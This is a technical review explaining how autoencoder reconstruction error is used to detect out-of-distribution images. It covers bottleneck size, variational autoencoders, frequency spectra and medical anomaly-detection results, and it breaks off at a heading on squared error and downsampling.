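# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution signal, and the role of image frequency

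## What a reconstruction-error detector is

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained on only one kind of image usually rebuilds that kind well and other kinds worse, so a high reconstruction error can signal an unfamiliar input. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Researchers who study factory defects or network intrusions usually call an OOD input an "anomaly".

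The detector is useful because most trained networks produce an answer for any input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives its users' selfies. The classifier should reject them, but without some check it will assign each one to a dish.

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes an early working example, a network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a test vehicle using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau trained the network on several hundred images recorded while a person drove a quarter to half a mile in about three minutes. The network had to output both the driver's steering direction and the camera image itself. Both outputs depended on a layer with far fewer hidden units than the image's 960 pixels, too few to hold every detail of an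 arbitrary picture. During training, these units came to encode features that recurred in the images, such as the position and orientation of road edges and lane markers.

Pomerleau then ran a trained network along a quarter mile that began as a single-lane path and turned into a two-lane street. The reconstructions matched the camera images closely on the single lane but much less closely at a fork and on the two-lane stretch, neither of which had occurred in training. Steering error rose in the same places, and its correlation with reconstruction error was 0.92 over this one short drive. The vehicle slowed down when reconstruction error rose. The system could also run two networks side by side, one trained on one-lane roads and the other on two-lane roads, and steer by whichever had the lower reconstruction error. It drove on roads of one, two and four lanes at up to 30 miles an hour by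 selecting among networks in this way.

### From training to alarm

Most later detectors drop the steering and keep the autoencoder. The builder trains it on ID data alone. The autoencoder then reconstructs each new input, and the detector flags the input as OOD if the error between the input and its reconstruction exceeds a fixed threshold. Nobody has to collect OOD examples, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

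In symbols, let x be an image of n numbers, one per pixel. The encoder f turns x into a code, z = f(x), and the decoder g turns the code back into an image, x̂ = g(z). The bottleneck is whatever limits the information that passes from encoder to decoder. In the simplest design it is the length of the code: an image of 784 numbers might have to pass through a code of 32. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input gives the residual, r = x − x̂, which again has one number per pixel. Squaring those numbers and averaging them gives the mean squared error:

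MSE(x) = (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / n

Training adjusts the weights of f and g to minimize the average MSE(x) over the training images. At test time, MSE(x) becomes the score, and the detector labels x as OOD when this score exceeds a threshold τ. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, state the rule in this general form and mention other distances that can replace squared error, including absolute difference and structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. A common way to choose τ is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, as in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026), a preprint on radar signals.

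The VAEs in that title are variational autoencoders, which make the code random. For each input the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a bell curve with its own mean and width for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a sample from it. Training minimises the sum of two terms, which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes as a reconstruction loss and a regularisation term:

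VAE loss = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from a fixed prior distribution p, commonly a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If q matched the prior exactly for every image, the code would carry no information about the image. The penalty therefore acts as a bottleneck even when the code is long. A VAE also estimates how probable an input is. Yoon and colleagues point out that this estimate and the reconstruction error rarely lead to the same decisions, so a result for "a VAE detector" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used as the score.

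Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector correctly flags against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images have errors of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have errors of 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image has the higher error in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to have lower errors than ID inputs.

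An input can be unfamiliar in different ways. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes of object appear, from covariate shift, in which the input looks different but may belong to a known class. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift. But a plain autoencoder has no class labels, and its score depends only on pixels, so a familiar road in fog could raise the error as much as an unfamiliar road in sunshine.

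### What frequency means in an image

Mean squared error gives every pixel equal weight, regardless of how the pixels are arranged. Separating an image into components by how quickly brightness varies across it helps show what kind of content an autoencoder has failed to reproduce.

A row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 10, 12 has a mean of 11. Subtracting the mean leaves −1, +1, −1, +1. The row is therefore the sum of a constant part, which has frequency zero, and an alternating part, which varies as fast as a row of pixels can and so has the highest possible frequency.

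Rows that vary at a middling pace need patterns in between. For four pixels, these four patterns are enough to build any row:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), which is constant
- (1, 0, −1, 0), which completes one cycle across the row
- (0, 1, 0, −1), which is the same wave moved along by one pixel
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which completes two cycles

The example row is 11 times the constant pattern plus −1 times the alternating pattern, with none of the other two. A Fourier transform calculates these amounts for a row of any length. Adding the patterns together in those amounts returns the original row exactly.

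A photograph has two dimensions, so its waves also run down the image and along diagonals, but the principle is the same. Low frequencies carry slow changes, such as the shading of a wall, the gradual brightening of a sky and the rough layout of large shapes. High frequencies carry grass, hair, sensor noise and the sharpness of edges. Removing the high frequencies blurs an image, while removing the low ones leaves outlines and grain.

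Squared error can be added up over frequencies just as well as over pixels, and the total comes out the same. This is Parseval's theorem. Suppose an autoencoder receives the row (10, 12, 10, 12) and returns (10, 10, 10, 10). The residual is (0, 2, 0, 2), and its squared error summed over pixels is 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Now split the residual by frequency. Its mean is 1, which as a constant row (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sum of squares of 4. The remainder, (−1, 1, −1, 1), also has a sum of squares of 4. The total is again 8. The two parts add without any cross term because the patterns are at right angles to one another: multiply any two of them pixel by pixel, add up the products, and the result is zero. In general, if R₁ to Rₙ are the Fourier coefficients of the residual in the usual unnormalised convention, then

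r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² = (|R₁|² + |R₂|² + … + |Rₙ|²) / n

The terms on the right, grouped into bands from low to high frequency, form the error spectrum. It shows how the error is distributed across frequencies, which mean squared error does not. For the same input, the reconstructions (11, 11, 11, 11) and (9, 11, 9, 11) both have a mean squared error of 1, so a detector that thresholds mean squared error cannot distinguish them. The first has the right overall brightness but no detail, so all of its error is at the highest frequency. The second has perfect detail but is slightly too dark across the whole row, so all of its error is at frequency zero.

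The choice of distance also matters. Pomerleau measured reconstruction error as 1 minus the correlation between the image and its reconstruction, rather than as squared error. He chose correlation because it ignores differences in mean and contrast, which sometimes varied even on familiar roads. By this measure, the row that came back slightly too dark has an error of zero. He had therefore removed the frequency-zero part of the error, which is the difference in mean, long before anyone analysed these detectors by frequency.

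### How the idea spread

Later authors disagree about whom to credit. Yoon and colleagues trace the method to *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, a 1995 paper by Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, who wanted to learn a class from positive examples when negative ones are few or missing. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the positive examples. Their scheme drew on Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. Pomerleau had cited the same model. Japkowicz's 2001 follow-up, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, reports that the autoencoder classified more accurately than an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world problems and equally well on the third.

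Also in 1995, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues trained an autoencoder on spectra from healthy electric motors (*A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*). In laboratory tests, its error was small for healthy motors and larger for a faulty motor, and the group later built a monitoring system around the autoencoder.

Other papers begin their history of the method with Sakurada and Yairi (2014), *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, which brought it into the deep-learning period. They compared autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data along straight directions, on simulated data from the Lorenz system and on spacecraft telemetry. The autoencoders caught subtle anomalies that linear PCA missed, and they needed less computation than kernel PCA, its nonlinear extension. Richter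 and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, again used the detector on a vehicle with a camera, this time to decide when a robot should rely on its neural network. The robot navigated 50% faster than under a cautious baseline policy in familiar kinds of surroundings, and it reverted to cautious behaviour in novel ones.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) counts reconstruction models among the earliest and most common neural approaches to anomaly detection. Reconstruction is less prominent in OOD detection, a name that dates only from 2017. Yang and colleagues list it as one of four families of OOD detection methods, alongside those that use a classifier's outputs, a model of the data's density, or distances between features. They cite three reconstruction works under OOD detection and more than a dozen under anomaly and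 novelty detection. They remark that comparing pixels seems unpopular in OOD detection because training takes a lot of computation.

### The assumption behind the method

All of these detectors assume that a model trained on ID data reconstructs OOD data worse than ID data. The abstract of *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks* states explicitly that a new input must belong to the trained class if the network generalises to it, and cannot belong to that class if the network fails to generalise.

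The training objective does not ensure that an autoencoder reconstructs out-of-distribution images poorly. It averages reconstruction error over the training images, so images outside the training set do not affect it. Two autoencoders could reconstruct every training image identically, and so have the same training loss, while one turns any other image into a grey blur and the other copies it perfectly. The first would be an ideal detector and the second would be useless. A network that copies every input exactly, known as an identity mapping, even achieves the lowest possible loss.

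A probability density must total one over all possible inputs, so raising it on the training data means lowering it elsewhere. A plain autoencoder's reconstruction error has no such constraint. Yoon and colleagues built the constraint into an autoencoder by adding a training term that raises the reconstruction error on samples drawn from the model itself. But they note that VAEs, which are formally normalised probability models, also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, so normalisation alone does not prevent this.

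Recent work treats the assumption as something to check case by case. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in the preprint *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, reject it as a general rule, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), also a preprint, calls it "not generally reliable". The detector is still in use. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in the preprint *OOD-RL-Bench*, include it among eight baseline methods for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. They use the same squared error as the score and warn against reading it as a calibrated probability that something is wrong. Where the assumption does hold, the reason must lie outside the loss, and the bottleneck is the first place to look.

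## Choosing the bottleneck and why familiar inputs are reconstructed better

The simplest autoencoder with a bottleneck has an exact solution. It shows why such a network usually reconstructs familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones, and which unfamiliar inputs are exceptions.

### The linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder multiplies the input by one matrix to get the code, then multiplies the code by a second matrix to get the reconstruction. Suppose the input has n numbers, the code has only d, and the builder subtracts the average training image from every input so that the ID data have mean zero. The best such network keeps the part of the input that lies along the d directions in which the training data vary most, and discards the rest (Bourlard and Kamp, 1988; Baldi and Hornik, 1989). These directions are the top principal components (in photographs, mostly smooth, low-frequency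 patterns). The code can mix the components in any reversible way, but the decoder undoes the mixing, so the reconstruction is always the same projection onto these components, x̂ = Px. Bouman and Heskes apply these results to anomaly detection.

The residual is then (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, and P is symmetric, so the squared length of the residual simplifies to xᵀ(I − P)x. This equals tr((I − P)xxᵀ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Now take inputs from any distribution with mean m and covariance S. The average of xxᵀ is S + m mᵀ, so the expected error is

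E‖x − x̂‖² = tr((I − P)(S + m mᵀ))

This is the squared error summed over all n numbers, and dividing by n gives the MSE. For ID data, m is zero and S is the covariance of the training distribution, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the principal components. The expected error is then the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and no other projection onto d directions gives ID data a lower error. The bottleneck favours familiar inputs because the network can keep only a few directions, and training fits all of them to the ID data.

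The error on OOD data depends only on their values in the discarded directions. In a simple example, each input has three uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, and their variances in the ID data are 9, 4 and 1. With a code of two numbers, the network keeps the first two coordinates and replaces the third with zero, so the expected ID error is 1. OOD data with variances 1, 1 and 9 vary less overall than the ID data, but mostly in the third coordinate. Their expected error is 9, so the detector tends to catch them. OOD data with variances 9, 4 and 0.1 have an expected error of 0.1, so they look more familiar than the training data.

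Even with a ninefold difference in average error, the error distributions overlap a lot. If all three data distributions are Gaussian, the AUROC is about 0.80 for the OOD data with an error of 9, because many of those inputs have a third coordinate near zero. For the data with an error of 0.1, it is about 0.20, well below chance. A detector that used the exact ID density would also get this second case wrong, because inputs with covariance diag(9, 4, 0.1) are closer on average to the centre of the ID distribution than ID inputs are, and are unusual only as a group.

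A shifted mean follows the same rule. An offset of (0, 0, 3) adds 9 to the expected error, but an offset of (3, 0, 0) or even (3000, 0, 0) adds nothing. A linear autoencoder can therefore perfectly reconstruct an input that is far from all of its training data.

### Nonlinear networks and the slope of the density

A nonlinear network can keep different directions in different regions of the data, so it can follow curved patterns. No equally simple error formula covers every such network, but *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) gives one for two kinds of training. A denoising autoencoder receives a training image with added noise and is trained to return the clean image. The contractive autoencoder studied in the paper receives the clean image and is penalized if its reconstruction changes a lot when the input changes a little.

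Let p(x) be the density of the ID data and σ² the variance of the noise (or the weight of the penalty). Alain and Bengio proved that, as σ² goes to zero, the best possible reconstruction approaches

x̂ ≈ x + σ² ∇log p(x)

where ∇log p(x), the gradient, points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The residual is therefore about −σ² ∇log p(x), and the squared error is about σ⁴ times the squared length of the gradient. For the denoising autoencoder this makes intuitive sense. Given a noisy image, the clean original more probably lay on the side where ID images are more common, so the best guess moves a little way uphill.

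For Gaussian data with mean zero and variance s² in some direction, the gradient of the log density is −x/s², so the denoising network shrinks the input by a fraction of about σ²/s². With ID covariance diag(9, 4, 1) and σ² = 0.1, it removes about 1% of the first coordinate, 2.5% of the second and 10% of the third. The linear autoencoder with a two-dimensional code keeps the first two coordinates and removes the third entirely. Both networks reconstruct variation best in the directions where the ID data vary most, but the fraction removed by the denoising network increases gradually as the variance falls.

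It also does so without a narrow code. In one of Alain and Bengio's experiments, the inputs were two-dimensional points along a spiral, and the hidden layer had 1,000 units. The network could easily have copied every input, and only the training noise discouraged this. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) similarly describes such regularisation as a way to stop the network from learning the identity function, so that error is low at the training examples but high in general.

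In the formula, reconstruction error depends on the slope of the log density, which can be zero even where the density is low, so the error doesn't measure how improbable an input is. Suppose the ID data come equally from two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3. The density at 0 is only about 2% of its value at the peaks, but the slope there is zero because the pulls towards the two peaks cancel. The formula therefore predicts almost no error at 0. At 4, the density is about 27 times higher than at 0, but the slope is steeper, so the predicted error is larger. On Alain and Bengio's spiral, the error was also close to zero both on the spiral itself and halfway between its arms. They concluded that an earlier interpretation of the error as the negative log density was mistaken.

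The result is also weakest far from the training data, where many OOD inputs lie. It assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network, perfect training and very little noise. With so little noise, nearly every training input lies close to an ID image, so the loss barely constrains the network farther away. Alain and Bengio trained their spiral network several times and showed two of the most visually appealing results, partly because the reconstruction could behave badly far from the data. More noise would cover a wider region, but the network would then learn a blurred version of the density. The theorems don't cover a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a penalty.

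### Too narrow and too wide

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* that if the bottleneck is too small, the network reconstructs even ID inputs poorly, but if it is too large, the network can learn the identity function and reconstruct OOD inputs too. They suspect that having to tune the bottleneck for each dataset is a major reason researchers have neglected reconstruction methods for OOD detection.

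The three-number example shows both failures. The table gives the expected error for each code size and adds another OOD distribution. With a code of size zero, the network always returns the ID mean.

| Numbers in the code | ID data, diag(9, 4, 1) | OOD data, diag(1, 1, 9) | OOD data, diag(1, 20, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

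With no code, the error measures only distance from the mean, and the OOD data with covariance diag(1, 1, 9) have lower error than the ID data. With a code of size three, the network copies every input, so the error is zero for both. A code of size two gives the largest relative gap between ID and OOD error for diag(1, 1, 9) but no gap for diag(1, 20, 1), which a code of size one would separate well from the ID data.

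Real networks show a similar pattern. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, trained the same autoencoder with codes of between 1 and 128 numbers. They used healthy images of 64 by 64 pixels from four medical datasets, two of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain MRI scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021), and tested whether the error separated new healthy images from diseased ones. These are some of the AUROCs:

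| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

On every dataset, the AUROC rises and then falls as the code shrinks. The best code size is 4 for both sets of X-rays, but 32 and 16 for the MRI datasets, Brain Tumor and BraTS2021. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to MRI slices varying more between healthy people and between levels of the brain, so the network needs a longer code to describe them. Using a code of size 4 on Brain Tumor would lower the AUROC by about 16 points from its best value. With a single number in the code, the ordering on Brain Tumor reverses, and healthy scans tend to have higher errors than scans with tumours.

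Cai and colleagues also report that a plain autoencoder with the best code size beats three more elaborate models, including a VAE. The comparison favours the plain autoencoder, because they picked its code size using the test results and left the others at a default of 16. At a code size of 16, the plain autoencoder and the VAE are within about 0.02 of each other on all four datasets. The VAE also locates tumours better on BraTS2021, the one dataset with pixel-level labels.

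### Compressing as far as ID reconstruction allows

In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) gives a reason for making the code as compact as possible. Suppose a network is trained on cats, and its decoder turns every code in the region occupied by ID images into an ID-like image. If the encoder sends a photograph of a truck into that region, the decoder returns something like a cat, and the error is large. If the truck's code lies outside the region, the decoder's output is unconstrained and may well be the truck. Zhou's simplest example is an image of all zeros, which a network without offset terms encodes as zeros and reconstructs exactly, however unlike the training data it is.

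According to Zhou, reconstruction error is therefore a valid measure of unfamiliarity under two conditions. The input's code must fall among the codes of ID images, and the decoder must be able to rebuild ID images from their codes. Compression helps with the first condition. If training confines ID codes to a small space, the network has to use nearly all of it to tell ID images apart, which leaves little room for stray codes inside. A code outside the space is then easy to recognise as foreign. But with too much compression, the decoder can't rebuild ID images, so Zhou recommends compressing the code as far as possible while the network can still reconstruct ID data.

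Zhou tested how sensitive this balance is by varying the weight on the term that compresses the code. In the version with a single decoder, AUROC improved at first as the weight decreased, then fell rapidly. A version that reconstructs the output of one layer at a time, so that no decoder has to recover all the lost information, performed well over a wide range of weights. Both versions reconstruct features from a trained classifier instead of pixels, partly because pixels contain more detail than a compact code can hold. The evidence therefore supports the trade-off in general but does not show how far to compress a code for reconstructing images.

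### Does a small code prevent copying?

Researchers disagree about how serious a danger identity mapping is. You, Cui and colleagues (2022) call it the "identical shortcut" in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They trained three kinds of network to reconstruct features that a pretrained image classifier had extracted from defect-free images. The images covered 15 categories of industrial objects and textures, and they trained each network on all 15 together. They measured test AUROC every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For all three networks, it rose to a peak and then dropped severely, while the training loss kept falling.

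They start with a single layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix and adds an offset. Training can bring the loss to zero by making the matrix the identity and the offset zero, but the layer then copies defects as accurately as everything else. They argue that training is more likely to lead to copying as the normal data become more varied, because modelling 15 categories is hard and copying is easy. When they trained a separate multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the three networks, on each category, AUROC kept rising as the loss fell. Their remedies change how the network processes features without changing the size of the code. One adds noise to the input features and trains the network to recover the clean ones, as in a denoising autoencoder. That change alone raised their baseline's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.950.

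Cai and colleagues object that this account leaves out the size of the code. Their autoencoder has a code of d numbers between two layers of D numbers each. For the network to copy everything, the product of the two weight matrices around the code would have to be the D-by-D identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dd adjustable weights, so they conclude that the network cannot learn the identity mapping if d is less than D/2. In their experiments D was 1,024, so the limit was 512.

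The conclusion is correct for linear layers, and it is stronger than counting equations suggests. A product of matrices that passes through d numbers has rank at most d, so it cannot be the D-by-D identity for any d below D. More importantly, the proof only rules out copying every possible input, whereas a detector fails if it copies the anomalies that actually occur. Even a very narrow code can reconstruct a tumour whose features lie within the retained directions. Every code size in Cai and colleagues' table is far below 512, yet the AUROC on VinDr-CXR with a code size of 128 is below 0.5. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks still reconstruct some abnormal regions.

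The network also did not start copying its inputs above the limit. On RSNA, widening the code beyond 512 no longer reduced the errors, but training images still had lower errors than new healthy images, and diseased images had the highest errors. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity.

You et al. analysed a layer with no narrow code, whereas Cai et al. analysed one with a narrow code, so the two groups were largely describing different networks. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, a 2024 preprint, attributes copying to the model and the training method rather than to the number of categories. On a toy dataset, a plain autoencoder learned this shortcut even when trained on a single class. The preprint treats interference between classes as a separate difficulty.

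Cai and colleagues use information theory to address the remaining anomalies. They treat a diseased image as a healthy image plus a lesion. The ideal code would then carry all the information in a healthy image and none about the lesion, so its entropy (roughly, the number of bits needed to specify it) should match that of the healthy data. This explains why the best bottleneck size varies between datasets. But matching the entropy only sets how much information the code can hold, so a code with exactly the right capacity could still use some of it to describe a lesion at the expense of healthy detail.

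The length of a code is also a poor measure of its capacity, since a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information. In *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, a preprint on medical images, Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026) set the limit in bits. Their network squeezes each number in the code into the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise, which limits the information each number can carry. The code has 32,768 numbers for an image of 16,384 pixels, so its length alone creates no bottleneck. On the seven datasets of a medical benchmark, with clean images as training input, the mean AUROC peaked at 0.805 with a limit of about 6,200 bits per image. It fell to 0.590 when they effectively switched the noise off. Their image-level score compares features from a pretrained network, so these figures do not carry over directly to pixel error, but they show that a very long code can work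 if something else limits the information it carries.

Hanaoka and colleagues also trained the network to remove artificial blobs from its input images. With this training, the mean AUROC was 0.797 without the bottleneck and 0.828 with the best single bottleneck setting. Corrupting the training inputs prevented most of the drop in AUROC from leaving out the bottleneck, which is consistent with the role of noise in Alain and Bengio's analysis.

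### What ID validation data can show

A builder who has no OOD examples can still detect a bottleneck that is much too narrow by using held-out ID images for validation. When the bottleneck is that narrow, the error is high on both training and validation images and drops sharply when the builder widens the code. The residuals also contain recognisable ID content, such as the outline of a rib in a healthy chest X-ray.

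A bottleneck that is too wide is harder to recognise because all the ID measurements look good. The error is low on both the training and validation sets and the gap between them is small, but the same is true of a narrow code that describes simple data well. A clear gap between training and validation error, like the one on RSNA, rules out a network that copies everything, but the network may still copy the anomalies of interest. Choosing the code size with the lowest validation error, as is normal elsewhere in machine learning, would be a mistake here. In the three-number example, it selects a code of three, which detects nothing. Training time raises the same problem. In You and colleagues' 15-category runs, the loss kept falling after detection had peaked. They checked AUROC during training, but note that this is impractical in real use because the anomalies are not available.

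Random noise can be used to test whether a network simply copies its input, since a network that reproduces noise accurately will reproduce almost anything. The test is crude because a network that fails to reproduce noise may still copy a smooth, unfamiliar image.

Researchers have often used test results to choose the bottleneck. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), the benchmark that Hanaoka and colleagues used, found that adjusting the code size was the most effective way to control what the code holds. It also found that existing approaches still rely on test results to find the best size, and Cai and colleagues say that their own work does too. Hanaoka and colleagues had no validation set, so they used test performance to pick one setting for all datasets. Choosing the noise level separately for each dataset would have raised their mean AUROC from 0.828 to 0.847, which they call an optimistic upper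 bound. Published results for a tuned bottleneck therefore tend to be better than someone building a detector without OOD examples should expect.

*MedIAnomaly* proposes estimating the entropy of the ID data and adjusting the code to match it, which would remove the need for test results. But no choice based on ID data alone can suit every kind of OOD input. In the three-number example, the ID errors are the same whether the OOD data have covariance diag(1, 1, 9), which favours a code of two, or diag(1, 20, 1), which favours a code of one. In a real case, Graham and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the same weights and bottleneck, it had an AUROC of 0.75 against photographs of faces and 0.03 against photographs of house numbers.

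## Why low frequencies are reconstructed more easily, and how to measure it

An autoencoder with a narrow code keeps mostly the low-frequency patterns in photographs. It loses fine detail even from images like those it was trained on, so part of its reconstruction error measures how detailed an input is. The training loss, the layers that shrink the image and the order in which networks learn frequencies can all add to the effect, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

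### The spectrum of natural images

In natural photographs, the amplitude of the component waves falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency. Power is amplitude squared, so it falls roughly as 1/f². A wave that completes eight cycles across the image has about 1/64 the power of a wave that completes one.

Low frequencies account for most of the variance in images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Suppose a row of four pixels is treated as a ring, so that the last pixel is next to the first. Across the training images, each pixel has a variance of 4, a covariance of 2 with each neighbour, and a covariance of 1 with the pixel opposite. The first row of the covariance matrix is then (4, 2, 1, 2), and each later row is the same list shifted by one place. This matrix multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 9, the two one-cycle patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0,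 1, 0, −1) by 3, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) by 1. The four Fourier patterns are therefore the principal components of the data, with variances of 9, 3, 3 and 1. If neighbours tended to differ, with a covariance of −2, the constant pattern would have a variance of 1 and the alternating pattern a variance of 9.

The same holds for a row of any length if the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, a property called translation invariance. Write the covariance as c(x − x′). For a wave of frequency k and any phase α,

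Σₓ c(x − x′) sin(kx + α) = λₖ sin(kx′ + α), where λₖ = Σ_z c(z) cos(kz)

The result is the same wave multiplied by λₖ, its variance. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the proof from a textbook. The proof expands sin(kx + α) around x′, and half of the terms cancel because c is the same in both directions.

Real images have this property only roughly, because they have borders and because, in a set of chest X-rays for example, the ribs are always in about the same place. But Ramesh and colleagues found that the match still largely holds, with lower-variance components corresponding to higher-frequency waves.

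Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, combine the two facts to predict what a linear autoencoder does to photographs. Let the code have r numbers and the images K colour channels. A wave that completes i cycles across the image and j cycles down it survives only if

i² + j² ≤ r / (πK)

A disc of radius ρ contains about πρ² pairs (i, j), and each pair uses one number in the code for every colour channel. A 32 by 32 colour image has three channels, so a code of 300 numbers has room for 100 pairs, which gives a radius of about 5.6. The pixel grid can hold waves of up to 16 cycles in each direction, but the network keeps only those of up to five or six cycles, so it acts as a low-pass filter even though nobody designed it as one.

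### An example with eight frequencies

Suppose an image consists of eight independent waves, or modes, with frequencies from 1 to 8 and variances of 1/f². The variances add up to 1.527. A linear autoencoder with a code of three numbers keeps the first three modes, which have a combined variance of 1.361, or 89% of the total. The expected error is the remaining 0.166, all of it at frequencies 4 to 8.

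A linear autoencoder's error depends only on what it discards, so the score here measures only fine detail. An ID image with an unusually large amount of fine detail therefore scores higher than an OOD image with very little.

Energy is less concentrated in real images because they have two dimensions. The ring around frequency f contains about 2πf waves, so the total energy in a ring falls as 1/f instead of 1/f². With eight rings, the lowest three hold about 67% of the energy in 17% of the waves. Ramesh and colleagues report much more concentration in CIFAR-10, where five of the 3,072 principal components hold 90% of the variance. A 1/f² spectrum alone would not produce that figure. Overall brightness, which has frequency zero and so isn't covered by the 1/f² rule, probably accounts for much of the difference.

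### What a variational autoencoder removes

A VAE also favours low frequencies, but its cutoff is gradual. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analysed the linear case, in which the model treats each image as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise with variance s in every pixel. The loss divides the squared error by 2s, so s determines how much the reconstruction error counts against the KL penalty.

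At the best solution, the network drops any mode whose variance v is at most s. For a mode with a larger variance, the encoder multiplies the input by √(v − s)/v and the decoder multiplies the result by √(v − s), so the mode comes back scaled by

(v − s) / v

The missing fraction is s/v. Under Alain and Bengio's formula, a denoising autoencoder has the same form of shrinkage, with the variance of the training noise in place of s.

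The table compares this rule's results for the eight-mode image with s = 0.1 to those of the three-number linear autoencoder. Relative error is the error divided by the mode's variance.

| Frequency | Variance | Error, linear autoencoder | Scaling, VAE | Error, VAE | Relative error, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 81% |
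| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 | 100% |
| Total | 1.527 | 0.166 | | 0.306 | 20% |

These figures assume that the detector decodes the mean of the code distribution. If it decodes a random sample instead, sampling adds s(v − s)/v to the expected error of each mode that survives. The error is then exactly 0.1 at each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and the total rises to 0.466. Two detectors built on the same trained VAE can therefore have quite different error spectra.

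Many people who train VAEs set s without realising it. Adding the squared error summed over all pixels to the KL term, with equal weights, is equivalent to setting s = 1/2. Averaging the squared error over n pixels instead gives s = n/2, or 392 for a 784-pixel image. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, each pixel's variance is at most 1/4, so the variances of all the modes sum to at most 196. Every mode's variance is then below s, and a linear VAE trained this way returns the same average image for every input. Multiplying the KL term by a constant, as many VAE variants do, also changes s.

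The alternative is to learn s during training. Lucas and colleagues show that the best value is the average variance of the modes that don't fit in the code. With a three-number code and the eight modes above, this is 0.166/5, or about 0.033, and the network keeps all three modes at 97%, 87% and 70% of their amplitude. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning s as a remedy for posterior collapse, in which a VAE ignores part of its code, and report that the linear analysis also predicts how deep VAEs behave. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) disputes the remedy because collapse may or may not occur whether s is learned or fixed.

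### Squared error and downsampling

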